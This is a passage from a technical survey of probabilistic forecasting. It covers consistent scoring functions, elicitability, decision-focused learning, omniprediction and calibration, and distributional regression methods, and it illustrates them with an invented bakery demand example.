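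| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| "Mr. Bayes" | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist, who ignores the data, beats the statistician on absolute error and percentage error, and the optimist beats him on relative error. The statistician loses because he doesn't adjust his forecast to the error measure, as the last row shows. There, Mr. Bayes has the statistician's knowledge but is also told which measure applies, so he forecasts $\sigma_t^2$ for squared error, $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$ for absolute error, $2.366\,\sigma_t^2$ for relative error, and a number just above zero for percentage error. He has the best score in every column, tied with the statistician only on squared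 error.

Percentage error rewards forecasts that are too low. When the outcome is close to zero, an ordinary miss becomes a very large percentage, while a forecast of almost nothing is never wrong by more than 100%. In three surveys of businesses from 1995 to 2007 that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used this measure.

There are two ways to make the request complete. The person asking can announce the error measure in advance, so that forecasters can find the best number for it. Or the person can name a functional, such as the mean or the 80% quantile, and then score the answers with a measure that suits it. Gneiting calls a scoring function $S$ consistent for a functional $T$ if

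$$E_F[S(t,Y)] \le E_F[S(x,Y)]$$

for every distribution $F$, every forecast $x$, and $t = T(F)$. In words, nobody can expect a better score by reporting anything other than the functional. It is strictly consistent if every other report has a strictly worse expected score. Squared error is consistent for the mean and the pinball loss for a quantile, but neither is the only choice. Under mild conditions the scoring functions consistent for the mean are exactly those of the form

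$$S(x,y) = \phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y-x)$$

with $\phi$ convex, and $\phi(x) = x^2$ gives squared error.

A functional is elicitable if some scoring function is strictly consistent for it. Means and quantiles are elicitable, but the variance is not. Suppose a strictly consistent scoring function for the variance existed. The distributions $N(0,1)$ and $N(10,1)$ both have variance 1, so a report of 1 would have the lowest expected score under each of them. The expected score under an equal mixture of the two is the average of the two expected scores, so 1 would also be the best report for the mixture. But the mixture has a variance of 26. Gneiting proves that conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, is not elicitable for the same reason, although banks and investors use it widely. Fissler and Ziegel (2016) later proved that it is elicitable jointly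 with the corresponding quantile.

Another reason to forecast the whole distribution is that no proper scoring rule can rank forecasts of conditional value-at-risk alone. A risk manager can instead compute the figure from a predictive distribution and judge that distribution with a proper scoring rule.

### If the forecaster knows the loss

A baker who will always pay 2 dollars for a pie and charge 10 needs only the 80% quantile of demand. Estimating the rest of the distribution looks like wasted effort, because it doesn't affect how many pies to order. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, made the general objection that someone with limited data should not solve a more general problem as a step towards the one at hand.

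Liu gives an example of how a forecast that is more accurate overall can lead to worse decisions. A driver chooses between a route with a fixed cost of 1 and one whose cost depends on a feature $x$, such as the weather. The driver only needs to know where the uncertain route's expected cost crosses 1, which is near $x=1$. A least-squares line fits the data well overall but crosses 1 at $x=4$, so the driver takes the wrong route for every $x$ between the true crossing and 4. Another line fits much worse but crosses 1 in the right place. Data from $x>4$ improve the fit but don't help the driver, whose choice there is already clear.

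Operations researchers compare three ways of getting from past data to a decision, and the baker's problem can illustrate them:

- Sample average approximation picks the order that would have cost least over the recorded days. For the baker, this amounts to sorting the record and taking the value 80% of the way up.
- Estimate-then-optimise fits a distribution, such as a normal curve, by maximum likelihood and then computes the best order for it.
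- Decision-focused learning, or integrated estimation and optimisation, also uses a family of distributions, but chooses the member whose orders would have cost least over the recorded days.

With one product and a normal curve, decision-focused learning gives the same order as sorting the record, because any order is optimal for some normal curve. The two methods differ when one model is used for many decisions, such as orders for ten products whose demands depend on one shared parameter.

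Suppose the baker has 50 days of records and demand really is normal. By large-sample formulas, the order from the fitted curve has a standard error of 3.3 pies, compared with 4.0 for the order from the sorted record. These errors cost the baker about 0.76 dollars a day with the fitted curve and 1.14 with the sorted record, relative to the best possible order. Estimating the whole distribution works better here, contrary to the maxim, because every observation helps to locate a normal curve, while the order from the sorted record depends little on values far from the 80% point.

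Suppose demand has the lopsided distribution from the earlier table, but the baker still fits a normal curve. As the record grows, the baker's order approaches 116.8, while the best order is 112.2. With 500 days of records, using the fitted curve costs the baker about 1.1 dollars a day more than the best order, nearly all of it because the curve has the wrong shape. Ordering from the sorted record costs only about 0.16 dollars a day more. The normal curve costs the florist less, about 0.34 dollars a day in the long run, because it is closer to the true distribution at the 20% quantile.

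Research finds the same pattern in much more general problems. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares methods for making decisions with nonlinear costs. It measures each method by its regret, the expected cost of its decision minus the lowest possible expected cost. If the family of distributions contains the true one and data are plentiful, estimate-then-optimise does best, decision-focused learning comes next, and sample average approximation does worst. The ordering applies to the whole distribution of the regret, so estimate-then-optimise is the least likely to exceed any given level of regret. It does best because maximum likelihood estimates the parameters as precisely as large samples allow, and the regret depends on the error in the parameters. If the family does not contain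 the true distribution, the order reverses.

That result implies that the ranking flips as soon as the model is wrong by any amount, and no model is exactly right. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) partly fills this gap by deriving bounds for finite samples. Large regrets are less likely with decision-focused learning when the model is clearly wrong, and with estimate-then-optimise when it is nearly right.

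*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's error with the sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ observations. Estimate-then-optimise has the lowest regret when the model's error is much smaller than the noise, and sample average approximation does when it is much larger. When the two are about the same size, estimate-then-optimise has the lowest variance and the highest bias, sample average approximation has the lowest bias and the highest variance, and no method always has the lowest regret. In the paper's simulations of a newsvendor with several products, decision-focused learning had the lowest regret in this intermediate case.

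Lan and colleagues also show that both the size and the direction of the model's error matter. Some errors have almost no effect on the decision. For example, multiplying a bell curve by $1+tz$ and setting negative values to zero gives a non-normal distribution, but when $t$ is small, a forecaster who fits a normal curve with a fixed spread loses almost nothing.

The maxim is therefore good advice for someone who distrusts the model, has plenty of data and faces a loss that will not change. With little data and a reasonable model, the model's assumptions add information that the data lack, so the general problem can be easier to solve well. Liu likewise notes that decision-focused learning can be less efficient when the model is right, because the step from predictions to decisions discards much of the information in the data. A forecaster rarely knows which case applies. A fitted distribution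 also remains useful when the loss changes. If the price of flour raises the baker's unit cost from 2 to 4 dollars, the baker can read the new order, the 60% quantile, off the same distribution, but could not get it from an estimate of the 80% quantile alone.

### Users the forecaster has never met

A weather service can't collect the loss function of everyone who reads its forecasts, so it can't train a separate model for each reader. Diebold, Gunther and Tay proved that the correct distribution would serve them all, but forecasters generally can't learn it exactly from data. Computer scientists have therefore looked for a weaker property that forecasters can achieve and that still protects every user.

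In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) consider predicting whether a person has an infectious disease. The prediction may inform the decision to let the person take a walk or to let them work in a nursing home, where a mistake would do far more harm. A model trained to minimize the loss for one decision may discard information needed for the other. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise falls evenly between 0.8 and 1. The mean is then 0.54 and the median 0.83, and neither can be calculated from the other alone.

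An omnipredictor is a single predictor that users can adapt to their own losses afterwards, without going back to the data. For a yes-or-no outcome $Y$, let $h(X)$ be the predicted probability given the features $X$, and let $k_\ell$ be the rule that turns a probability into the best action under the loss $\ell$. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) gives the requirement as

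$$E[\ell(k_\ell(h(X)),Y)] \le \inf_{f \in \mathcal{H}} E[\ell(f(X),Y)] + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \ell \in \mathcal{L}.$$

For each user whose loss is in $\mathcal{L}$, an omnipredictor must give an average loss no more than $\varepsilon$ above what they would get from the rule in a comparison class $\mathcal{H}$ that is best for their loss. The true probabilities would satisfy this for every class and every loss.

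Gopalan and colleagues proved that a predictor can meet this standard for a wide range of convex losses if it is multicalibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the observed frequencies within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall. The guarantee doesn't require the true probabilities to belong to a particular model family, whereas fitting, say, a logistic regression and adapting its output to each loss does. But a multicalibrated predictor may fail for nonconvex losses or against a somewhat richer class of rules. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) describes a second route that combines ordinary calibration with the weaker condition that the prediction errors average out to zero when weighted by each function in a given class.

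Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, consider forecasts made one at a time, such as a daily probability of rain, for a user whose payoffs the forecaster doesn't know. When a user chooses the best action given the forecast, their loss is a proper scoring rule. To protect every user, the forecaster must therefore do well on every proper scoring rule at once, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that doing well on one is not enough.

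In a counterexample from Kleinberg and colleagues, it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always announces either 0% or 100%, and is right 80% of the time on both wet and dry days. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, is 0.20 for this forecaster and 0.25 for one who always says 50%. Lower scores are better, so the bolder forecaster ranks first. Suppose a user bets on the weather each day. A bet on rain wins 0.9 if it rains and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, and a bet on dry weather wins 0.1 if it stays dry and loses 0.9 if it rains. A user who hears 50% every day always bets on rain and gains 0.4 a day on average. A user who believes the bolder forecaster bets on dry weather whenever the forecast is 0%, although it rains on a fifth of those days, and gains only 0.3. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that under every bounded proper scoring rule,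 a forecaster can similarly score better and still leave some users worse off.

Calibration removes the problem. If the forecaster said 20% and 80% instead, this user would bet on rain every day and get back to 0.4, while a user with even odds would still profit from knowing which days are likelier to be wet. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a user with bounded payoffs who acts on the forecasts can do worse than one who acts on the long-run frequency by at most four times the forecaster's total calibration error. This is a low benchmark, though, because a forecaster can meet it by announcing the long-run frequency of rain every day, which doesn't show which days are likelier to be wet.

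Calibration is also more than users strictly need, and it is slow to achieve. Against the worst possible sequence of $T$ outcomes, total calibration error must grow at least as fast as $T^{0.528}$. Kleinberg and colleagues instead use regret, the forecaster's total penalty minus that of the best constant forecast in hindsight. Their U-calibration error is the largest regret over all bounded proper scoring rules, and it can be held to order $\sqrt{T}$. Earlier algorithms had regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ even under squared error, for which $\log T$ is possible. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that achieves roughly $\sqrt{T}$ for every bounded proper scoring rule and $\log T$ for every smooth one. Over 10,000 forecasts, $\sqrt{T}$ is 100 and $\log T$ is about 9, before constant factors. A user whose scoring rule is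 smooth therefore gives up little by relying on a general-purpose forecast.

### Users who don't need probabilities

All of this assumes that users know their losses and are willing to calculate. In *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2016), the statistician Adrian Raftery reviewed five problems in which probabilistic forecasts had played an important part, and found five types of user. Low-stakes users, such as somebody deciding whether to take a jacket, don't need probabilities. General assessors want a rough idea of the uncertainty, and change assessors want to know whether a new figure is out of line with expectations. Risk avoiders want to keep the chance of a bad outcome small, so a single percentile may be enough for them. Only decision theorists write down a loss function and minimise its expected value, and Raftery thought this approach suits a limited range of applications.

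Raftery advises forecasters to talk to users about their goals and spare them unnecessary detail, which may mean reporting only one percentile. Gneiting likewise accepts that reporting rules, markets and habit will often require a single number. These points weaken the case for publishing the whole distribution more than the case for estimating it. Whoever prepares a single number for low-stakes users must still choose between the mean, the median and other functionals, and for the lopsided demand above, the mean and the median are six units apart.

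## Regression that estimates a whole conditional distribution

The baker in the newsvendor problem knew the distribution of demand, but a real baker has only records of past demand and perhaps some known fact about tomorrow. Suppose the bakery is in a port, where a timetable shows how many cruise ships will dock tomorrow. The records below cover eighteen days and are invented, with the numbers simplified to keep the arithmetic short.

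| Ships | Pies demanded on the six days | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86, 93, 98, 102, 107, 114 | 100 |
| 1 | 112, 126, 136, 144, 154, 168 | 140 |
| 2 | 138, 159, 174, 186, 201, 222 | 180 |

Each ship adds 40 pies to average demand and makes demand harder to predict. Distributional regression is meant to capture both effects by estimating the whole conditional distribution of the response (demand) given the covariate (the number of ships).

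### What least squares already implies

Ordinary least squares chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared errors, which here is $100 + 40x$ for $x$ ships. The textbook model behind it is $Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. That model already specifies a conditional distribution:

$$P(Y \le y \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{y - \beta_0 - \beta_1 x}{\sigma}\right),$$

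where $\Phi$ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that give the recorded values the highest probability density, yields the same line and $\sigma = 19.7$. Ships therefore slide the bell curve along but never change its width or shape.

A baker who wants the 80% quantile would then stock 117 pies when no ship is due, although demand never passed 114 on those days. With two ships due, the baker would stock 197, which demand exceeded on two of the six days. An overall check would not reveal the problem, because the model's 80% intervals contain 14 of the 18 outcomes, or 78%.

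Hothorn and colleagues find the limitation of a fixed width in most established regression models. Transforming the response first, as the Box–Cox model and the Cox model for survival times do, does not remove it. In those models the covariates only shift the transformed response, so they have no separate influence on its variance or skewness.

*Rage Against the Mean* (Kneib, Silbersdorff and Säfken, 2023) sorts the main alternatives to mean regression into four classes: models for location, scale and shape; transformation models; density regression; and regression for quantiles and related functionals. The classes differ mostly in how much they assume about the shape of the distribution.

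### Covariates for location, scale and shape

The most direct remedy keeps a named family of distributions but lets every parameter depend on the covariates. Generalized additive models for location, scale and shape (GAMLSS), which Rigby and Stasinopoulos introduced in 2005, take the form

$$Y \mid x \sim D\big(\vartheta_1(x), \dots, \vartheta_K(x)\big), \qquad \vartheta_k(x) = h_k\Big(\beta_{k0} + \sum_j f_{kj}(x_j)\Big).$$

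Here $D$ is the family, the $f_{kj}$ are smooth functions, and $h_k$ keeps each parameter in its permitted range. For example, an exponential function keeps a standard deviation positive. Fitting usually maximizes the likelihood minus a penalty on functions that wiggle too much.

For the bakery, take a normal distribution with mean $\beta_0 + \beta_1 x$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x) = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 x$. Maximum likelihood minimises

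$$\sum_i \left[\log \sigma(x_i) + \frac{(y_i - \beta_0 - \beta_1 x_i)^2}{2\,\sigma(x_i)^2}\right].$$

The model matches the mean and standard deviation of each of the three groups exactly, because the means lie on one line and the standard deviations (9.1, 18.2 and 27.3) lie on another. The fitted distribution has mean $100 + 40x$ and standard deviation $9.1 + 9.1x$. Letting the standard deviation change with $x$ adds one parameter and raises the log-likelihood by 3.1. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises each parameter by the equivalent of one unit of log-likelihood, therefore favours this model over one with a constant standard deviation.

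Klein (2024), in *Distributional Regression for Data Analysis*, modelled wasting (low weight for height) among children in the Nigerian state of Kano, with sex and age as covariates. A normal model whose standard deviation varied had an AIC of 5,428, against 5,462 for one with a constant standard deviation (lower is better). Compared with the first model, the constant version underestimated the risk of severe wasting in babies under ten months and overestimated it in children over 40 months.

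The weak point of GAMLSS is that it uses the same family $D$ for every observation. If demand had one peak on quiet days and two on busy ones, a normal model could not reproduce it with any choice of smooth functions. Klein adds that the parameters of many families are not means or variances, which makes their effects hard to interpret. There are also too many combinations of family and covariates to compare them all.

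### A separate line for each quantile

Quantile regression, due to Koenker and Bassett (1978), drops the family. It models the $\tau$-quantile directly, in the simplest case as

$$Q_\tau(x) = \beta_0(\tau) + \beta_1(\tau)\,x,$$

and chooses the coefficients that minimise the total pinball loss at level $\tau$. With six observations in a group, the pinball loss at the 80% level is lowest at the fifth smallest value. In the bakery's records these values are 107, 154 and 201, which lie on the line $107 + 47x$. The same reasoning gives $93 + 33x$ for the 20% quantile. A further ship thus raises the upper quantile by 47 pies and the lower one by only 33, so the gap widens as demand grows. The methods recommend the following stocks for a baker who wants the 80% quantile.

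| Method | No ships | One ship | Two ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, constant spread | 116.6 | 156.6 | 196.6 |
| Normal model, spread depends on ships | 107.7 | 155.3 | 203.0 |
| Quantile regression | 107 | 154 | 201 |

The two methods that let the spread vary nearly agree at the 80% level but differ in the tail. At any level above 5/6, quantile regression returns the line through the largest value in each group, $114 + 54x$. Its 99% quantile with two ships is therefore 222, the highest demand on record. The normal model gives 244 because its tail extends beyond the recorded values. Whether 244 is the better estimate depends on whether the normal shape holds that far into the tail, and eighteen days of data are too few to determine that.

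Quantile regression can also produce quantiles that cross, because the lines are fitted separately and two straight lines with different slopes always meet somewhere. The bakery's lines meet at $-1$ ships, which does no harm because the number of ships can't be negative. But suppose that advance orders $x$, in dozens, make demand steadier, and that the fitted lines are $80 + 10x$ for the 20% quantile and $120 + 5x$ for the 80% quantile. They cross at $x = 8$. For a day with ten dozen advance orders, the 20% quantile would be 180 and the 80% quantile 170, which is impossible because a distribution's 20% quantile can't exceed its 80% quantile.

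Fitted quantile lines can also cross inside the range of the data when the levels are close together and there are few records. Hothorn and colleagues list several repairs, including fitting all the levels jointly in one model and sorting the fitted quantiles at each covariate value so they increase with the level. Sorting restores a valid distribution but does not correct the lines that crossed. In Klein's data on malnutrition, four separately fitted quantiles between 5% and 50% did not cross.

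### Modelling the distribution function itself

For a fixed threshold $v$, the chance that demand $Y$ is at most $v$ is the mean of a variable that equals 1 if $Y \le v$ and 0 otherwise. Regression with yes-or-no outcomes can therefore estimate a distribution function. In the bakery's records, demand was at most 154 pies on 6 of the 6 days with no ships, 5 of the 6 days with one, and 1 of the 6 days with two. Repeating this calculation at every threshold estimates all three distributions.

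Conditional transformation models join these regressions into one. They assume

$$P(Y \le y \mid x) = F\big(h(y \mid x)\big), \qquad h(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} h_j(y \mid x),$$

where $F$ is a fixed CDF, often the standard normal, and $h$ increases with $y$. Each $h_j$ depends on both the response and the covariates, so the covariates can alter the spread and skewness as well as the centre. A normal regression is the special case in which $h$ is a straight line in $y$.

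To fit the model, Hothorn and colleagues minimise the average loss over all $N$ observations and a grid of $n$ thresholds:

$$\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \rho\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y_i \le v_k\},\, F(h(v_k \mid x_i))\big).$$

With squared error for $\rho$ this is, up to a constant, the continuous ranked probability score. Squared error and the log-likelihood of the yes-or-no outcome both provably lead to the true conditional distribution. Absolute error does not, because it is minimized by predicting a probability of 0 wherever the true probability is at most one half, and 1 wherever it is higher.

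*Top-down Transformation Choice* (Hothorn, 2017) compared such models with ones that assume a normal distribution, using the body mass index of 16,427 people in Switzerland, divided into ten groups by sex and smoking habits.

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, one variance | 11 | −47,010 |
| Normal, a variance for each group | 20 | −44,801 |
| Flexible transformation for each group | 60 | −43,564 |
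| One transformation for each sex, shifted by smoking | 20 | −43,602 |

Separate variances improved the fit greatly, but for women the normal curve still missed the lower tail. The last model fits far better than the normal model with ten variances and has the same number of parameters, so most of the remaining error came from the shape of the curve. However, it expresses the effect of smoking as a shift on the transformed scale, which can't be read directly as a change in body mass index. Transformation models also assume that the effects of different covariates add up on that scale, which may not be true.

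### An ordering in place of a formula

Sometimes a forecaster is sure only of a direction. More ships mean more demand, in the sense that for every threshold $y$ the chance of demand at or below $y$ falls, or at least does not rise, as the number of ships grows. Isotonic distributional regression uses this ordering and nothing else. As defined by Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2020), in *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, it is the set of distributions that has the lowest average CRPS on the data while respecting the order. For covariate values $x_1 < \dots < x_n$, the solution has a closed form:

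$$\hat F_i(z) = \min_{k \le i}\ \max_{j \ge k}\ \frac{1}{j-k+1}\sum_{l=k}^{j} \mathbf{1}\{y_l \le z\}.$$

The formula averages neighbouring shares whenever the raw shares break the order. Suppose demand was at most some threshold on 3 of the 6 days with no ships, 1 of the 6 days with one ship and 2 of the 6 days with two. The share rises from one ship to two, which breaks the order, so the method pools those two groups and assigns 3 in 12, or 25%, to both. The bakery's records never break the order, so the fit reproduces the recorded distribution for each number of ships.

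Henzi and colleagues prove that the solution is unique, and that it is also the best fit that respects the ordering under a wide class of other proper scoring rules, including the pinball loss at every level. The quantiles cannot cross, and the user has to choose only the ordering. Henzi and colleagues found the method competitive with techniques that meteorologists had built for forecasting rainfall, and they recommend it as a benchmark.

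Isotonic regression averages away real structure where its assumed ordering is false. A possible rail strike might change demand from $N(100, 10^2)$ to $N(105, 30^2)$, which raises the mean slightly and triples the spread. Each distribution has 40% of its probability below 97.5, and below that point the order reverses, because very low demand is more likely when a strike is possible. Isotonic regression would pool the two kinds of day there and understate the risk of a very poor day under the strike. It also gives no probability to values outside the recorded range, so it estimates zero chance of demand above 114 pies on a day without a ship.

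### Networks that output bins or samples

Neural networks can estimate a conditional distribution without a formula for its shape. *Deep Distribution Regression* (Li, Bondell and Reich, 2019) divides the range of the response into bins and trains a classifier to predict the probability of each bin. Dividing each probability by the width of its bin gives a density. The loss is the sum of the binary losses at all the cut-points, as in a transformation model, and the CDF always increases because every bin has a positive probability. Narrow bins contain few observations each, while wide bins hide detail in the distribution. Averaging over many random sets of cut-points makes the estimate depend less on the choice of bins.

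Engression, a method by Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen, generates samples instead. A network $g(x, \varepsilon)$ takes the covariates and a random input, and each new draw of $\varepsilon$ gives another possible outcome. Training minimises

$$E\,\lvert Y - g(x,\varepsilon)\rvert - \tfrac12\, E\,\lvert g(x,\varepsilon) - g(x,\varepsilon')\rvert,$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are independent draws. The first term pulls the samples towards the outcomes, and the second rewards samples that differ from each other, which stops them from collapsing onto the median. For a single response the sum is the expected CRPS of the network's distribution. For the bakery, a good solution would be $g(x,\varepsilon) = 100 + 40x + 9.1(1+x)\,\varepsilon$ with a standard normal $\varepsilon$.

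Users of such a network must estimate every probability by simulation. With 1,000 samples from a normal distribution, the estimated 80% quantile has an error of about 5% of a standard deviation, but the estimated 99.9% quantile depends on only one or two of the samples.

### What a distribution costs in data

*Risk Bounds For Distributional Regression* (Madrid Padilla, Madrid Padilla and Chatterjee, 2025) shows that, in several settings, the error in estimating a whole conditional CDF shrinks at the same rate as the error in estimating a conditional mean. The paper estimates the CDF threshold by threshold, as the mean of a yes-or-no outcome: whether the value is at or below the threshold. The CDF error is the squared gap between the estimated and true CDFs, integrated over thresholds and averaged over observations. This equals the amount by which the expected CRPS exceeds its minimum.

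For isotonic distributional regression with one covariate, the expected error is at most a constant times $n^{-2/3}$ for $n$ observations, so halving the bound takes 2.8 times as much data. This bound requires only the ordering, not smoothness. If the probabilities change smoothly along the covariate, trend filtering achieves a rate of $n^{-2r/(2r+1)}$, where a higher $r$ means a smoother change. With $r = 2$, halving the error takes 2.4 times as much data.

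Suppose the true function of many covariates is built from simpler functions, each with its own smoothness $p$ and number of inputs $M$. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error bound for neural networks then shrinks at the slowest of the rates $n^{-2p/(2p+M)}$ for these functions. If the slowest has $p = 1$ and $M = 10$, the rate is $n^{-1/6}$, and halving the error takes 64 times the data. Regression for the mean slows in the same way when many covariates interact. The bound holds for all thresholds at once, so adding thresholds does not worsen it.

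These results are good evidence that estimating a distribution doesn't require a huge dataset, but they have three limitations. The convergence rates omit constant factors, which can determine whether the estimate is accurate enough at $n = 18$. The error measure is also barely sensitive to mistakes in the tails. If a forecast gives zero probability to exceeding a threshold and the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the squared error at that threshold is only one millionth. Finally, the theory assumes independent observations, but successive values of a time series usually depend on each other. Madrid Padilla and colleagues leave dependent data to future work.

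### Pretrained models for tables

A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on a very large number of datasets, mostly synthetic. The user supplies a table of covariates and responses, and the network returns a predictive distribution for each new row without further training. TabPFN outputs probabilities for bins of the response, and TabICL outputs quantiles.

Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026), in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*, tested three tabular foundation models on 39 real datasets with 50 to 20,000 training rows. The competitors included normal, log-normal and gamma regressions, several with a varying spread, as well as boosted trees that predict 49 quantiles, Bayesian trees and three kinds of neural network. They tuned most of the competitors and left the foundation models at their default settings. Their main score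 for a predicted density $\hat f$ is the average of $\int \hat f(y \mid x)^2\,dy - 2\hat f(Y \mid x)$, which the true density minimises. The table gives average ranks across datasets, where 1 is best.

| Training rows | TabPFN-2.5 | RealTabPFN-2.5 | TabICL | Best other method | Datasets on which a foundation model came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 7.0 | 6.6 (Student's t regression) | 32 of 39 |
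| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 8.4 (spline-based network) | 36 of 39 |
| 20,000 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.4 (spline-based network) | 12 of 16 |

TabPFN's lead is largest at moderate dataset sizes and shrinks as the other methods get more data. Another test used about 500,000 galaxies, and the task was to estimate redshift, which is related to distance, from brightness in five colours. TabPFN with 50,000 galaxies beat every other method trained on the full set.

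The TabPFN models were less impressive on calibration, where they fell to the middle of the field from 5,000 rows upwards, behind a network that outputs a mixture of normal curves. They also lost on data whose response takes only a few values, such as the BlackFriday retail data, where a simple network with bins stayed ahead even at 20,000 rows. Both TabPFN versions ran out of memory on a dataset with 384 covariates and 20,000 rows.

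Newer models have since overtaken these. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) is a larger comparison, covering 101 datasets with at most 2,400 training rows each. On 8 September 2026, ExaOneTabular and TabPFN-3 led by CRPS with average ranks of 8.72 and 8.73, while RealTabPFN-2.5 had an average rank of 18.2. The order changed with the scoring rule, but the foundation models as a group were clearly ahead of boosted trees. A pretrained model is now the natural first thing to try for a forecaster with a modest table and no strong view about the shape of the distribution. Both benchmarks test models on rows held out from the same table, which is easier than predicting a future that may differ from the past.

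### Whether fitting a distribution spoils the mean

Training a model to estimate the spread as well as the mean may make its estimate of the mean worse. With a normal likelihood, this can happen because training gives less weight to observations where the model's estimated standard deviation $\sigma$ is large. The loss for one observation is $\log\sigma + (y-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so its negative gradient with respect to the estimated mean $\mu$ is $(y-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Under squared error, the negative gradient is proportional to $y-\mu$, with no dependence on $\sigma$.

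If that belief is right, the weighting makes the estimates more precise. Suppose the bakery's true standard deviations are 10, 20 and 30. With eighteen days of data, unweighted least squares estimates the effect of a ship on mean demand with a standard error of 6.5 pies. Weighting each day by $1/\sigma^2$ reduces the standard error to 5.6. Unweighted least squares would need about a third more days to reach the same precision.

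Training can go wrong when a flexible model's estimate of the noise absorbs its own poor fit. Suppose a network in training misses by about 1 unit in one region and 10 in another, and its estimates of $\sigma$ have adjusted to match. Under squared error, the gradient on the predicted mean is ten times as large in the badly fitted region as in the other. Under the likelihood it is $10/100$, a tenth of the other's, so training does little to improve the fit there. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022), by Seitzer and colleagues, identifies this as the reason such training gets stuck in poor fits, and suggests it is also why practitioners so often settle for a constant variance.

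Their remedy multiplies each observation's gradient by $\sigma^{2\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary likelihood training, and setting $\beta = 1$ gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. The recommended starting value, $\beta = 0.5$, gives the two regions in the example equal influence on the mean. A simpler safeguard is to fit the mean first and then model the spread of the residuals, as Izbicki and Rodrigues did in one of their tree-based baselines. However, this loses the benefit of weighting.

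Other losses for distributions can improve predictions of the mean. Ehsan Imani and Martha White's histogram loss trains a network to predict probabilities for bins, and the mean of the histogram is the point forecast. This often predicts better than a network trained on squared error. Imani, White and colleagues later attributed the gain mainly to easier optimisation, rather than to the network learning more about the data. If so, the advantage is specific to training neural networks, and a baker fitting a straight line shouldn't expect it.

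In pretrained models, the training loss seems to have little effect on the mean. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, trained RealTabPFN-2.5 further under various losses. Training with squared error reduced the typical error of the mean by about 1% on average, while scores for the density improved by less or got worse. Training on the score used for evaluation did not reliably give the best result. A model trained on a score that is related to the CRPS but gives large errors less weight ranked among the best across the whole family of related scores. The paper therefore treats the loss as a setting to choose by experiment.

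## From regression on covariates to forecasting from history

The baker could shuffle the eighteen days of records without changing the regression fits, because each day is a separate case, but if the shopkeeper shuffled the 300 days of demand, the shopkeeper could no longer see that a busy day tends to follow a busy day. Both are estimating a conditional distribution, and each problem is a special case of the other, though in different senses.

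### The past as covariates

One-step-ahead forecasting has the same target as distributional regression, with the information set in place of the covariates. If the information set contains only past values, the covariates are $x = (y_T, y_{T-1}, \dots)$. Koochali and colleagues define forecasting this way and call the history "the condition". In *Constructing Probability Forecasts*, his lectures on seasonal climate prediction, Tippett (2010) starts from regression and identifies its conditional distribution with the forecast distribution.

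This definition of forecasting applies to any series, but estimating the distribution by regression requires many cases described by the same covariates. A forecaster has nine earlier values to condition on at day 10 and 299 at day 300, so no two days have covariate vectors of the same length. This problem goes away if, for some number $p$, values older than the last $p$ add no information about the next value once those $p$ are known, and the distribution given those $p$ values is the same at every date. One-step forecasting is then distributional regression of each value on the $p$ values before it.

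This account leaves out much of what makes forecasting hard. In *Beyond Point Forecasts*, a survey of probabilistic forecasting, Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) list distributional regression as one family of methods among several. They name three things that shape uncertainty in a time series: dependence between successive values, change in the process over time, and the growth of uncertainty from one horizon to the next.

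### Regression as forecasting without memory

The relation also runs the other way. Let each case $t$ have covariates $x_t$, known in advance, and an outcome $Y_t$. A forecaster who has seen $T$ cases and knows the next covariates wants

$$P(Y_{T+1} \le y \mid x_1, \dots, x_{T+1},\, y_1, \dots, y_T).$$

This setting allows outcomes to depend on each other and the history to grow. Regression usually assumes that, given the covariates and some parameters $\theta$, the outcomes are independent and each follows a distribution $F_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t)$. If $\theta$ is known, the expression then reduces to $F_\theta(y \mid x_{T+1})$, which does not depend on the past outcomes. In practice $\theta$ is unknown, so the past outcomes still matter, but only as data for estimating it.

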